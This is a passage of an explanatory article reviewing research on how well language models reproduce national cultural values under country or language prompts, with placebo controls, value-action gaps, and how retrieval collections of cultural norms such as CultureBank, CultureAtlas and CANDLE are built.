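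An average over countries hides these differences. For Jordan and Finland alone, the mean distance falls from 2.15 to 1.40, so the prompt closes 35% of the gap, the same as for all 107 countries, even though the result for Finland got much worse. If we add Taiwan, the mean goes from 2.23 to 2.24 and the prompt appears to do nothing. The average also gives every country equal weight, so Andorra counts as much as India. Someone building a product for Finland would learn more from the Finnish figure than from the mean. On this evidence, they would do better to leave the country out of the prompt, at least for GPT-4o and these ten questions.

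### Prompt language against a named culture

Tao's prompts were all in English, so they don't show whether changing the language would have had the same effect. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested this in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, a 2025 preprint published in *Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. They used 63 questions, 24 from Hofstede's questionnaire and 39 from the WVS, and collected 332,640 answers from ten models. Each of the 11 languages stood for one country, and native speakers corrected the translations. The results describe the 2024 generation of models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large.

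One of their prompts was just the question in the local language. They dropped it from the main analysis because the models kept switching between answering as a human and answering as an AI. GPT-4, for example, sometimes rated leisure very important and sometimes not at all important, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need it. With the other three prompts, the model answered in the local language as "a human", in the local language as a person from the country (a Turkish person, for example), or in English as a person from the country.

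Bulté and Rigouts Terryn measured agreement with correlations, where 1 means that two sets of answers rise and fall together and 0 means that they are unrelated. For each question, they checked whether the models gave higher ratings for countries where people also gave higher ratings. They also checked, for each country, whether the models' answers across 23 WVS questions followed the same pattern as people's answers.

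| What the correlation compares | Local language only | Local language, culture named | English, culture named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, on one WVS question | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Countries, on one Hofstede dimension | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Questions, within one country | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

English prompts that named the culture were clearly the best at reproducing the differences between countries. For the pattern within a country, prompts that named the culture did about equally well in English and the local language. An English prompt that named no culture scored 0.39 on the within-country measure. Switching to the local language without naming a culture added 0.08, and naming the culture in English added 0.16.

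Changing the language altered the answers about as much as naming a culture did, but much of this variation was unrelated to how people in those countries differ. When the language was switched from English to Russian, the answers' correlation with those of Russian respondents fell from 0.30 to 0.23.

Other results on language are mixed. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) tested prompts for the United States and China and found that naming the country reduced the total distance by 18.7% in English but only 4.9% in Simplified Chinese. Yet GPT-4.1 came close to China's values when the prompt was in Chinese and named no country. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used 259 WVS questions and concluded that language can significantly steer models toward a country's opinions. Changing the language evidently works for some models and countries, but it is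 less dependable than naming the culture, and it cannot distinguish countries that share a language, such as Egypt and Morocco or Mexico and Argentina.

### The pull toward four countries

The models' answers in *LLMs and Cultural Values* were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan with every prompt. The table gives correlations across the WVS questions, averaged over the ten models. The first three columns of figures compare the models' answers with those of people in each country. The last column instead compares the answers to the English prompt naming that country with Americans' answers.

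| Country | English, no culture | Local language only | English, culture named | Same answers, compared with Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Iran | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Turkey | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Russia | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
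| Japan | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Germany | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Netherlands | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| United States | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Naming the culture improved on the English default for every country, most of all for Egypt. But a model asked to answer as an Indian person still resembled Americans (0.72) far more than Indians (0.20). The answers for Turkey, Brazil, China, Iran and Russia showed the same pattern less strongly. Outside the group of four, only the answers for Egypt matched their own country at least as well as they matched the United States, and the margin is tiny. Egypt's figures also rest on fewer questions, because the survey there left out four on sex and sexuality.

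The models can match Japan without a specific bias toward it because they lean toward values that Japanese respondents largely share. Japanese people's answers to these survey questions correlate strongly with those of Germans, Americans and the Dutch, and all four countries lie toward the secular and self-expression ends of the Inglehart-Welzel map.

Those values are a mix of neutral answers and a few firmly progressive ones. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), the models' average for homosexuality was 8.7, compared with 4.6 among people in the countries where the survey asked the question. The models put the environment ahead of economic growth in 98% of answers, while more than half of respondents in Egypt, Japan, the United States and Russia chose the economy. Chinese and French models answered much like the American ones.

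Bulté and Rigouts Terryn attribute the pull mainly to unbalanced training data and to training that rewards the most probable answer at the expense of minority views. They think developers may also have tuned the models toward inoffensive answers. The amount of text in each language does not fully explain the pull. Meta tuned its Llama model for Hindi and Portuguese but not for Dutch or Japanese, yet the model's answers still matched those of the Netherlands and Japan better than those of India and Brazil.

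These results seem to contradict Tao's on one point. Naming the Netherlands or Germany raised the correlation, whereas in Tao's study naming Finland or Switzerland increased the distance. Different countries and questions may be part of the reason, but correlation and distance also measure different things. Suppose people's average ratings on three questions are 4, 6 and 8, and a model gives 2, 6 and 10. The correlation is 1 because the pattern is the same, but the distance is not zero because the model has doubled the differences between the ratings. A prompt can thus improve the pattern of a model's answers while making them too extreme.

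### Which countries and subjects gain most

The studies broadly agree that countries with values far from the Western default gain most, because they have the most room for improvement. Jordan improved greatly in Tao's results, and did so again when Eren and colleagues used an optimised prompt on GPT-OSS 120B. The model moved 4.29 units closer to Jordan and only 0.14 closer to the United States. They saw similarly large shifts for many countries in Latin America, South Asia and Orthodox Europe.

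*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested eight models on six countries. Naming the country reduced the total distance for seven of the models. The United States, already the closest match, improved by another 13%, but Iran's total got 3.5% worse and France did much worse than expected. DeepSeek-V3's distance from China fell by 40%, while Claude Opus 4 and Mistral Large never came very close to any of the six countries.

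A large gain from prompting doesn't always produce a close final match, and the studies disagree about which populations prompted models match best. After prompting, GPT-4o was much closer to Jordan than to Finland on Tao's map. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the models matched the Dutch far better than the Egyptians, even though Egypt had gained more. The best-represented populations therefore depend on the questions and the measure, and anyone claiming that country prompts work especially well for the Middle East needs to specify whether they mean the gain or the final match.

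Prompts do best on religion. Asked how important religion is in their lives, on a scale from 1 ("very important") to 4 ("not at all important"), Egyptians average 1.03 and Chinese respondents 3.25. When prompted in English with the culture named, the models averaged 1.08 and 3.29. They also ranked countries well on casual sex and sex before marriage, and among Hofstede's dimensions they did best on individualism. They did worst on the importance of politics and on two questions about science, where they tended to reverse the real ranking of countries. Part of the difference between topics is statistical, since Bulté and Rigouts Terryn point out that large differences between countries are easier to reproduce than small ones.

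The type of measure also matters for questions about science. In the work by Wedgwood and colleagues, GPT-5.4 made some of its largest gains on a group of questions about religion and science. A model can get closer to most countries' answers by giving less pro-science answers for every country, and still fail to identify which countries are most enthusiastic about science.

Even where the ranking is right, the models make countries too similar. People's average rating of abortion runs from 2.06 in Egypt to 7.64 in the Netherlands, while the models' averages run only from 4.73 to 6.59, about a third of that range. On homosexuality, the models gave 7.75 for Iran, where people's average is 1.60, and 9.97 for Germany, where it is 7.86. These averages include prompts that changed only the language, so prompts that name the culture do somewhat better than this. But some models never rated homosexuality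 below 5 for any country, with any prompt.

### Do newer models repeat the 2024 pattern?

Models still lean toward self-expression values when the prompt names no country. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated that part of Tao's experiment with 12 models. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including Qwen and Yi models from China, were all in the self-expression half. Most of the 12 were small or dated, but the ten included the most recent, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its horizontal position was 1.28, much nearer the middle than GPT-4o's 3.66.

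This result is less precise than Tao's close matches with Finland and the Netherlands. The ten models were spread widely between traditional and secular values, and changing the prompt's tone moved one of them by 2.4 units, so their exact positions mean little. Nguyen and Ahmad also built their map from national averages instead of individual answers, so its distances can't be compared with Tao's.

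Eren and colleagues came closest to a full replication, following Tao's procedure on the same map. All five of their open-weight models fell on the self-expression side by default, and the plain country prompt closed between 29% and 56% of the gap. The results for GPT-4o and its predecessors fall mostly within or below this range. The two main findings from 2024, that models lean toward self-expression by default and that country prompts partly close the gap, therefore hold outside OpenAI's models.

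For more recent commercial models, the best evidence comes from *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), which put the ten map questions, for 40 countries, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. When the prompt named a country, the models generally placed it close to its position in the latest survey. The study asked what share of the country's adults would choose each option and averaged ten such estimates, rather than asking for one answer from an average citizen. A model could therefore estimate that 60% of people trust others instead of choosing a single answer for the whole country. Because GPT-4o was tested with a different method and the axes are on a different scale, there is no way to work out how much of the apparent improvement comes from better models and how much from a better question.

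Daryani and colleagues were mainly interested in change over time, where the models were weaker. When the prompt named no year, the answers tended to resemble the country as it had been several years before its latest survey. The researchers then named the year of each survey since about 1999 and compared the model's path across the map with the real one. The models reproduced only part of the movement, and they added movement for countries that had hardly changed. They rarely reproduced a country's return toward its earlier values. Many societies have moved toward secular and self-expression values over the decades, so a model that applies this trend to every country will often be roughly right. It will be wrong about the countries that went the other way, and a comparison with a single survey may not reveal the error.

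## Do better survey scores show that a model has taken on a culture's values?

A prompt that names Jordan can bring a model's answers closer to the Jordanian survey without adapting the model to Jordan in any useful sense. A better score counts as adaptation only if the answers stay much the same after trivial changes of format, such as reversing the order of the options. The cultural content of the prompt also has to be what changed the answers, since an irrelevant addition might have moved them just as far. Finally, the change has to carry over to questions outside the test and to the model's behavior.

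In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested several of these conditions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. In most experiments, they set the models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero and averaged three runs, so chance differences between runs explain little of what they found.

### Reversing the answer options

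Khan and colleagues tested stability with 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of cross-national survey questions introduced in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Each question had four answer options and human answers from 15 countries, including Britain, Japan, Nigeria and Pakistan. The prompts did not name a country. The researchers listed the options from "very important" to "not at all important" and then in reverse. They also varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its full text.

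They converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the effect of each format change with 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so 0.114 is about a third of a step. The effect of a format change was often larger than 0.114, so two researchers who listed the options in opposite orders could get results for the same model that differ by more than countries typically do.

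People are also sensitive to how a question is asked. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that several models reacted strongly to rephrased WVS questions, in ways that resembled human response biases. But survey organisations give every country much the same questionnaire, so a bias from the format affects countries similarly and partly cancels out when we compare them, which doesn't happen when we compare a model with people. A test in a single format therefore can't show that a model is "close to Finland" in general.

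Khan and colleagues also tested models' values with a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters from technology applicants in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, producing 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The models then rated the letters. Their typical rating on indulgence and restraint went from 1 to 4 when they had to explain their ratings before giving them. Their average rating on long-term orientation ranged from 2.92 to 3.74 depending on whether the prompt cast them as a job applicant, a career coach or a hiring manager. Ratings on power distance hardly changed under any of these variations.

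The paper calls the change of role trivial, which is debatable. A human applicant and a human manager might well prefer different letters, and the manager's prompt mentioned an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", which could by itself favour a forward-looking letter.

A missing answer option can even make a model appear to hold a value. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality, based on forced choices between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and its answers again produced a ranking of countries. When they added "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. They scored the answers more simply than Mazeika and colleagues did, so this is not an exact replication.

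Broad findings can hold up better than individual answers when the scale or prompt changes. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, a 2026 study of 90 societies, tested four models, including GPT-5. When the study replaced its scale of −2.5 to 2.5 with one of 0 to 100, the models still understated the differences between societies. A model's exact position on a cultural map shifts more easily, as Nguyen and Ahmad found when they changed the prompt's tone.

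### How a model can end up six times too far away

Khan and colleagues then tried to steer the models toward each of the 15 countries. Their first prompt began "Imagine you are a person from [country]" and asked the model to convince others that a typical person from there had chosen the answer. They produced a second prompt with DSPy's MIPROv2 search, which Eren and colleagues later used too. They optimised this prompt on 90 questions with the human answers supplied, and tested it on the other 90.

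Each set of answers became a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one for each question. The researchers measured the straight-line distance between lists, as on the cultural map but with one term for every question instead of one for each axis. The result is a ratio:

ratio = average distance between model and human answers / average distance between countries

A ratio of 1 would mean that models were as close to human answers as countries are to one another. The ratio was 6.14 with the hand-written prompt and 1.94 with the optimised prompt. Even the best single model scored 5.66 with the hand-written prompt and 1.38 with the optimised one. Khan and colleagues conclude that the people of another country are a better guide to a population's views than a model prompted to represent that population.

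Part of this distance arises because each model chose one option per question, while the human figures describe national populations. The paper doesn't say how it turned a country's answers into one number, but the likeliest method is an average. Here are two invented countries and one question:

| | Option scored 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40% | 15% | 15% | 30% | 0.45 |
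| Country B | 30% | 15% | 15% | 40% | 0.55 |

The two countries' averages are 0.10 apart. A model that correctly identifies A's most common answer picks the option scored 0, which is 0.45 from A's average, or 4.5 times as far away as B's average. Even the closest option, 0.33, is further from A's average than B's average is. A real citizen of A is also about 0.4 from the national average, so a ratio well above 1 does not mean that the model's answers are unlike a human's.

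But single answers can't easily account for all of the 6.14. If two countries differ by about 0.114 on a typical question, 6.14 times that is 0.70, or about two of the three possible steps. A model picking options at random would get closer than that to any national average. Either the prompted models kept choosing from the wrong end of the scale, or the ratio doesn't measure what it seems to. The paper is inconsistent about what the ratio measures. Its results refer to distances between models and people, but its description of the method refers to distances between model answers.

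The figure of 1.94 is easier to believe. By the same arithmetic, it comes to 0.22 per question, which is less than one step and smaller than the average citizen's distance from the average in country A. The fall from 6.14 to 1.94 is also encouraging, because it happened on questions the software had not used to optimise the prompt. But those questions had the same format as the ones it had used, so the models may have learned as much from the prompt about filling in this kind of questionnaire as about Jordan or Japan.

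### Two axes against 180 questions

These results look much less encouraging than those of Tao and colleagues, who found that naming the country narrowed GPT-4o's gap by about 35% across 107 countries and territories. Much of the difference comes from what each study measured.

Tao and colleagues combined ten answers into two scores, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a model is 0.3 too high on one question and 0.3 too low on another. If both have equal weight, the combined score is exactly right. If the two answers are measured separately, their distance from the correct answers is √(0.09 + 0.09) ≈ 0.42. With 180 separate questions, every error adds to the distance. The map's axes also reflect what countries differ on most, and averaging over ten wordings reduced the effects of phrasing.

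The two studies also use different baselines. Tao and colleagues compared the prompted model with the same model before prompting. Khan and colleagues compared the prompted model's distance from people with the distance between countries, and did not run the steering test without a country prompt. Both results could therefore be true of one model. If a prompt reduced the ratio of these distances from 9 to 6, it would close a third of the gap and still leave the model much further from a population than another country is.

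Which measure is more useful depends on the purpose. Errors that cancel out are tolerable when the goal is to place Jordan roughly among other societies, but not when it is to learn what Jordanians think about divorce.

A good position on two axes is also weak evidence that a model matches the rest of a culture. Khan and colleagues asked the models to complete Hofstede's questionnaire for different countries and grouped the countries by their scores, starting with one dimension and adding more. Groupings based on few dimensions predicted the fuller groupings little better than chance. With most of the dimensions included, agreement rose above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The human data followed the same pattern, so the problem isn't peculiar to models. Hofstede's dimensions measure different things, and a country's score on one doesn't reliably predict its score on another.

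Khan and colleagues do not conclude that tests of cultural alignment are worthless. They acknowledge that their experiments are limited and that models may give stable, steerable answers in narrower settings. They advise researchers to register a test's design before running it, as social scientists often do, and to invite others to try to show that the result doesn't hold.

### House numbers and favourite planets

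A model can produce even a stable match without any knowledge of the group. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) used American census questions and found that, whatever a model's training, they could predict which groups it would match best from how evenly each group's answers were spread. This is because a model that picks among four options at random will resemble a group that splits 30/20/25/25 far more than one in which 90% agree.

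Drug trials deal with a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo. In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to prompts. Four kinds of cue were cultural: a country, a personal name, a favourite food and a word for a relative. Five served as placebos: a disease, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet and a house number. Each kind had 30 versions, such as sushi and tagine for food or Saturn for planets, and each version appeared in five wordings.

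Mukherjee and colleagues added these cues to 50 questions from each of four datasets, which produced 270,000 answers per model. EtiCor, which covers regional etiquette, and CALI, which covers inferences that Americans and Indians may draw differently, were supposed to depend on culture. The science questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the moral questions from ETHICS were supposed not to. For each question, they measured how much the choice of options varied across the 30 versions of a cue. If a model responded to what the cues meant, its answers would vary most when a cultural cue was added to a cultural question, and very little otherwise.

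Only GPT-4 came close to this pattern. Answers from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied about as much with placebos as with cultural cues. On the science questions, where culture should make no difference, adding "India" changed 7 of Llama's 50 answers and "biryani" changed 14. One moral question described someone picking a neighbour's prized roses. When told to answer as a learner of the programming language Groovy, Llama judged the sentence by its grammar and called it acceptable, but when told to answer as a learner of Java, it called the act unacceptable.

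GPT-4's answers also varied on ETHICS, but they varied most on dilemmas that cultures might really resolve differently, so the variation was partly due to the dataset. In the preprint, Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that prompting alone could not make most models ready for culture-specific uses. In the published version's abstract, they make a narrower claim, casting doubt on cultural prompting for models whose answers arbitrary cues can easily change.

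The experiment measures how much the answers change but not in which direction. Naming a country could shift answers toward that country's, while giving a house number could shift them in all directions, and both could produce the same amount of variation. Equal variation is a good reason to distrust a study that reports only that a prompt changed the answers, but a weaker reason to distrust one that reports that they moved closer to the right country's.

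### A mixed result for larger models

Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, also ran a placebo test, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models rated how offensive or polite short texts were on a five-point scale. Some prompts described a real American rater by gender, race, age, occupation and education. Others gave a height, zodiac sign, house number, favourite colour and something the person enjoys. The table shows how far each profile moved the ratings on average, compared with a prompt without a profile.

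| Task | Model | Demographic profile | Placebo profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Politeness | GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The placebo shifted ratings as much as the demographics did, and shifted offensiveness ratings more. Schäfer and colleagues still conclude that demographic prompts have a real effect, because the shifts they cause follow a pattern. Claude's politeness ratings moved by 0.16 when the persona was under 25, and the shift grew fairly steadily with age, reaching 0.26 for personas over 65. House numbers produced shifts of 0.17 to 0.20 in no particular order.

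The age trend is decent evidence, but some of the other patterns are less convincing. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings moved about as much with a persona's star sign as with its gender. They moved by 0.29 for non-binary personas and 0.18 for men, and by 0.29 for people born under Cancer and 0.21 for those born under Gemini. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so we can't tell how much the ratings would vary if the same prompt were repeated. They also used American categories, so the result may not hold for countries.

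The best argument against a pure placebo effect from country prompts is that the answers often move in the right direction. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, models that answered as Egyptians and as Chinese people came very close to each country's real average on the importance of religion, and those averages lie near opposite ends of the scale. Prompting with house numbers would not produce that match. At least on religion, then, some of the effect of naming a country must come from what the model learned about it. How much of the effect on other subjects comes from such knowledge is an open question.

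### Have newer models passed these tests?

No one seems to have run a placebo test of country prompts on the leading models of 2026. The usual control is a prompt that leaves the country out. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) compares its country prompts with an instruction to answer as a human respondent, and *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), which covers 23 open models, uses a prompt with no demographic profile. With this kind of control, researchers can see what happens when they add a country or a profile, but they can't tell whether an irrelevant addition of the same length would have had a similar effect.

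The nearest recent test, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), gave simulated survey respondents lasting personal leanings, using Qwen and Gemma models. It checked whether answers to different questions were correlated as they are among real people. The error fell from 2.51 with ordinary demographic personas to between 1.65 and 1.70 with the new ones. Placebo personas, which had hobbies and routines instead, reduced the error to 2.10, about half as large an improvement. The leanings clearly mattered, but a lower error alone would not have shown this, because the placebos lowered it too.

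The study of everyday norms used a different control, testing every combination of four societies and four survey languages. Prompts in the local language had made the answers of its models, which included GPT-5, differ more between societies, removing between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in variation. The control showed that these added differences were not consistently correct, and the score for variation improved much more reliably than the models' accuracy about the societies.

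Almost any of these studies could easily add a wrong-country control, scoring the answers given "as a Jordanian" against survey results from Egypt, Mexico and Japan as well as Jordan. If the prompt brings the model closer to all four by similar amounts, it has probably just moved the model away from its usual answers.

### From questionnaires to conduct

Questionnaire answers can also fail to predict what a model does. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), six models stated whether they agreed with a value in a given country and setting, then chose between actions that reflected the value and actions that went against it. In one example about health in Nigeria, a model rejected the value of social power but picked the action that reflected it. The size of these gaps varied by value, culture and topic.

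*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that ten frontier models' answers to a standard values questionnaire only loosely matched the values behind their choices in concrete scenarios. The American and Chinese models chose almost identically in those scenarios, while 47 human participants differed widely. A developer who checked only the questionnaire could easily miss the gap between a model's answers and its choices.

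Yao and colleagues found that people's own questionnaire profiles barely predict their priorities in concrete situations, so it would be unfair to expect perfect consistency from a model. If Iranians say one thing in a survey and do another at dinner, a well-adapted model should reproduce both. Evaluators therefore need to compare the model's conduct with separate human data, such as what people in the culture advise or choose in the same situation.

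The cover-letter task that Khan and colleagues used is closer to real behaviour than a questionnaire, but its prompts named professional roles and no countries, so it doesn't show whether a model told to act for a Japanese employer would judge applicants as Japanese employers do. For the traveller in Tehran, a fair test would compare the assistant's advice with what Iranian hosts recommend to a foreign guest. It would then reword the request and replace "Iran" with another country to see whether the advice changes only when it should.

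## Where do retrieved norms come from, and how do they reach the model?

Retrieved norms give a model more information than a country's name does, but the model's answer depends on what the search finds and on who wrote the texts being searched.

### From question to answer

In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) built a system that works roughly as follows. The example question comes from the traveller in Tehran, who wants more of the food the hosts are offering.

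1. A model rewrites the question as a short query, such as "Iran, dinner guest, host offers more food".
2. An embedding model turns the query into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, and every entry in the collection already has one.
3. Software fetches the entries whose vectors are closest to the query's.
4. A language model can then check each entry against the original question and drop the irrelevant ones.
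5. Software inserts the remaining entries into the prompt.
6. The model answers.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. A query at (3, 4) and an entry at (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If the entry were at (4, −3), the similarity would be zero.

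A keyword search doesn't use vectors and ranks entries by the words they share with the query. It can miss an entry that contains "second helping" if the query contains "more food" instead. Zhang and colleagues used both keyword and vector search as baselines for NORMCRAFT.

Suppose the search returns these three entries, with invented wordings and scores:

| Entry | Similarity | Right country? | Right situation? |
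|---|---|---|---|
| "In Iran, dinner guests bring the host flowers or sweets." | 0.84 | Yes | No |
| "In China, guests leave a little food to show they have had enough." | 0.81 | No | Yes |
| "In Iran, a guest first declines more food politely, then accepts." | 0.79 | Yes | Yes |

A single similarity score mixes the country with the situation, so an entry that matches one of them very well can outrank an entry that matches both. If the system fetched only two entries, the useful one would never reach the model. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues saw this error several times when they asked models whether a character's behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The relevance check had limited benefit. Checking relevance is difficult here because the entry about flowers does concern Iranian dinners, and a model could reasonably call it relevant. Filtering by country would remove the Chinese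 entry but leave the one about flowers.

*CORAL* (2026), a paper on retrieval across languages, notes that rewriting a query can't help if the collection lacks the answer, and that it also fails when globally prevalent sources crowd out the local evidence. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about the most popular sports team in Ethiopia. Without retrieval, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash chose Real Madrid instead of the right answer, "coffee", short for the Ethiopian Coffee club. Their collection had no entry about the club, yet the model answered correctly in some versions of the system after receiving a general text on sport in Ethiopia. They suggest that the text steered it away from foreign teams, which would not have helped it choose between two Ethiopian options.

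The other option is to search the web instead of a fixed collection. A search engine replaces steps 2 and 3, and the model receives text from the highest-ranking pages.

### Comments, encyclopedias and web pages

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) built *CultureBank* from comments in which people describe their own experiences. They gathered 720,000 English TikTok comments posted between May 2019 and August 2023 under the hashtags #culturaldifference and #cultureshock. A classifier kept about 400,000 that seemed to concern culture, and Llama-2-70B extracted details such as the group, setting and behaviour from each. Software then clustered similar statements and dropped clusters with fewer than five, and another model summarised each remaining cluster. After a final filter for offensive content, 11,754 entries remained. A similar process on Reddit produced 11,236 more.

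Every entry has an agreement level, the share of statements in the cluster that support it. An entry about Norwegians eating sweets only on Saturdays has a level of 0.8, which could mean as few as four comments out of five. Another, which describes South Africans as frustrated at having to calculate prices and taxes, has a level of only 0.1. A system that inserted this entry without its agreement level would give the model a claim that most of the commenters had rejected.

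The commenters write in English, and many are describing a culture that surprised them. One entry filed under "American" is about Americans' confusion over electricity bills and driving habits in France. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to post when something shocks them, so the collection overstates differences and leaves out ordinary habits. Four annotators checked a sample of 200 TikTok entries and could trace 93.3% of them to related information online, but this doesn't show that the entries are true. The entries include the dates of the comments behind them, so a developer can exclude old ones.

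*No Culture Left Behind* (Fung, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) built CultureAtlas from Wikipedia, which, as an encyclopedia, has a different bias. The collection started with pages on topics such as holidays, dining etiquette and marriage in each country, and added pages up to two links away. It also included the same pages from the Wikipedia edition in the culture's main language, translated into English. A classifier removed sentences about specific events, and a further step rewrote the rest so that each made sense alone. These steps reduced 907,000 sentences to 127,000.

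The collection reflects what Wikipedia's editors could agree on, including some who write in the local language. It can include quite specific norms, such as married people in southern China typically giving red envelopes to unmarried people at the New Year. Human judges accepted 93.2% of the processed sentences, compared with 49.5% of the originals, but they checked only ten samples from each stage, and their reported backgrounds were American, Chinese, Korean and Indian. The acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence for the quality of entries on Botswana. Because the collection is a copy, it also misses later corrections to Wikipedia unless somebody rebuilds it.

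Coverage varies widely by country. Fung and colleagues counted the sentences that concern a particular province, city or other place within a country, and found about 42,400 for the United States, 18,400 for India and 8,500 for Italy. Iran had about 100, so a search for Iranian table manners would have little to draw on. Kuwait, Haiti, Jamaica and Iceland had none. Iceland's absence suggests that some of the zeros come from the processing and not from gaps in Wikipedia. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, who put both collections into their system, estimate that about 19% of all CultureAtlas entries and 25% of CultureBank entries concern the United States.

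The third collection, CANDLE, comes from 365 million English web pages. In *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2022) searched these pages for general statements about countries, religions and occupations, and sorted them into subjects such as food, clothing and rituals. For food in different countries, they narrowed 300 million sentences that mentioned a country to 13 million general statements, then to 769,000 about food, and finally to 8,800 clusters of similar claims.

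CANDLE ranks these clusters by "interestingness", the average of four scores: how often the claim appears, how specific it is, how well it fits the subject, and how distinctive it is. The distinctiveness score starts from a ratio:

distinctiveness = statements in all clusters / statements in clusters that make a similar claim

Suppose a collection has 10,000 statements about clothing. If 2,000 of them say that people in one country or another dress up for weddings, the ratio of all statements to those making that claim is 5. If only 20 say that brides wear red, the ratio is 500. CANDLE takes the logarithm of this ratio and rescales it to between 0 and 1.

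This keeps out empty statements such as "Chinese food is good". But it also favours what sets a country apart over what its people mostly do, so a model that receives only the top entries will get a rather exotic picture. One of the Chinese clothing entries says that only the emperor could wear yellow in ancient China, which doesn't tell a guest what to wear now. The source pages come with a web address, so a user can trace a claim, but an address doesn't show whether the custom is current.

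The writers could be almost anyone who publishes in English, including travel writers and restaurants. Nguyen and colleagues filter out phrases like "the menu" because they often come from advertisements. They also keep at most 500 clusters for each country and subject, which limits how much a widely discussed country can dominate. Even so, the United States is the only country whose states have their own entries.

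### Survey answers and norms written by a model

Surveys with representative samples come closest to recording what a country's ordinary residents think, although *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) notes that some scholars question whether answers are comparable across countries. To use a survey for retrieval, somebody has to turn its numbers into sentences, usually with a language model. The content then comes from the respondents, but researchers chose the questions and the model generated the wording.

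Survey norms also go out of date. In July 2026, the newest WVS wave available to Wedgwood and colleagues was still the seventh. *WorldValuesBench* (2024) reports 94,728 participants from 64 countries and territories in one release of that wave, so most of the world's countries are missing from it.

Sample sizes in the included countries are not proportional to population. After cleaning the data, *ACE-Align* (2026) had 2,609 respondents from Britain, 2,596 from the United States, 1,692 from India and 1,353 from Japan. These are reasonable samples for estimating national percentages. The differences in size matter more when a system searches for individual respondents, because a British user then has more possible matches than an Indian one.

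The bigger limitation is that the WVS doesn't cover subjects such as table manners. A sentence based on its answers might help a model discuss religion with someone from Iran, but it won't help the model advise a guest who wants more rice.

A developer can avoid all these collections by asking a model to write the norms. The model will produce them for any country and situation, but they come from its own training, and there is no source to check. When Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for short sentences on notable clothing in China, one of its answers was that people there wear coats and scarves in winter. A model trained to write norms may still depend on the older collections, since NORMCRAFT's training norms come from a dataset that builds partly on CultureAtlas.

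### Retrieving people instead of norms

*ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) searches 97,221 World Values Survey respondents for people who resemble the person whose answers the model is predicting. For each respondent, a model summarizes the answers to 207 questions about values by topic, producing 13 summaries, and then combines these into one paragraph. It writes a separate paragraph on demographics, based on 31 questions about country, age, education, religion and similar details. That makes 15 summaries per person, or almost 1.5 million in total.

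To answer a question on behalf of a new person, the system does the following:

1. It writes a paragraph about the person's demographics and turns it into a vector.
2. It finds the 100 respondents with the most similar demographic vectors, using cosine similarity.
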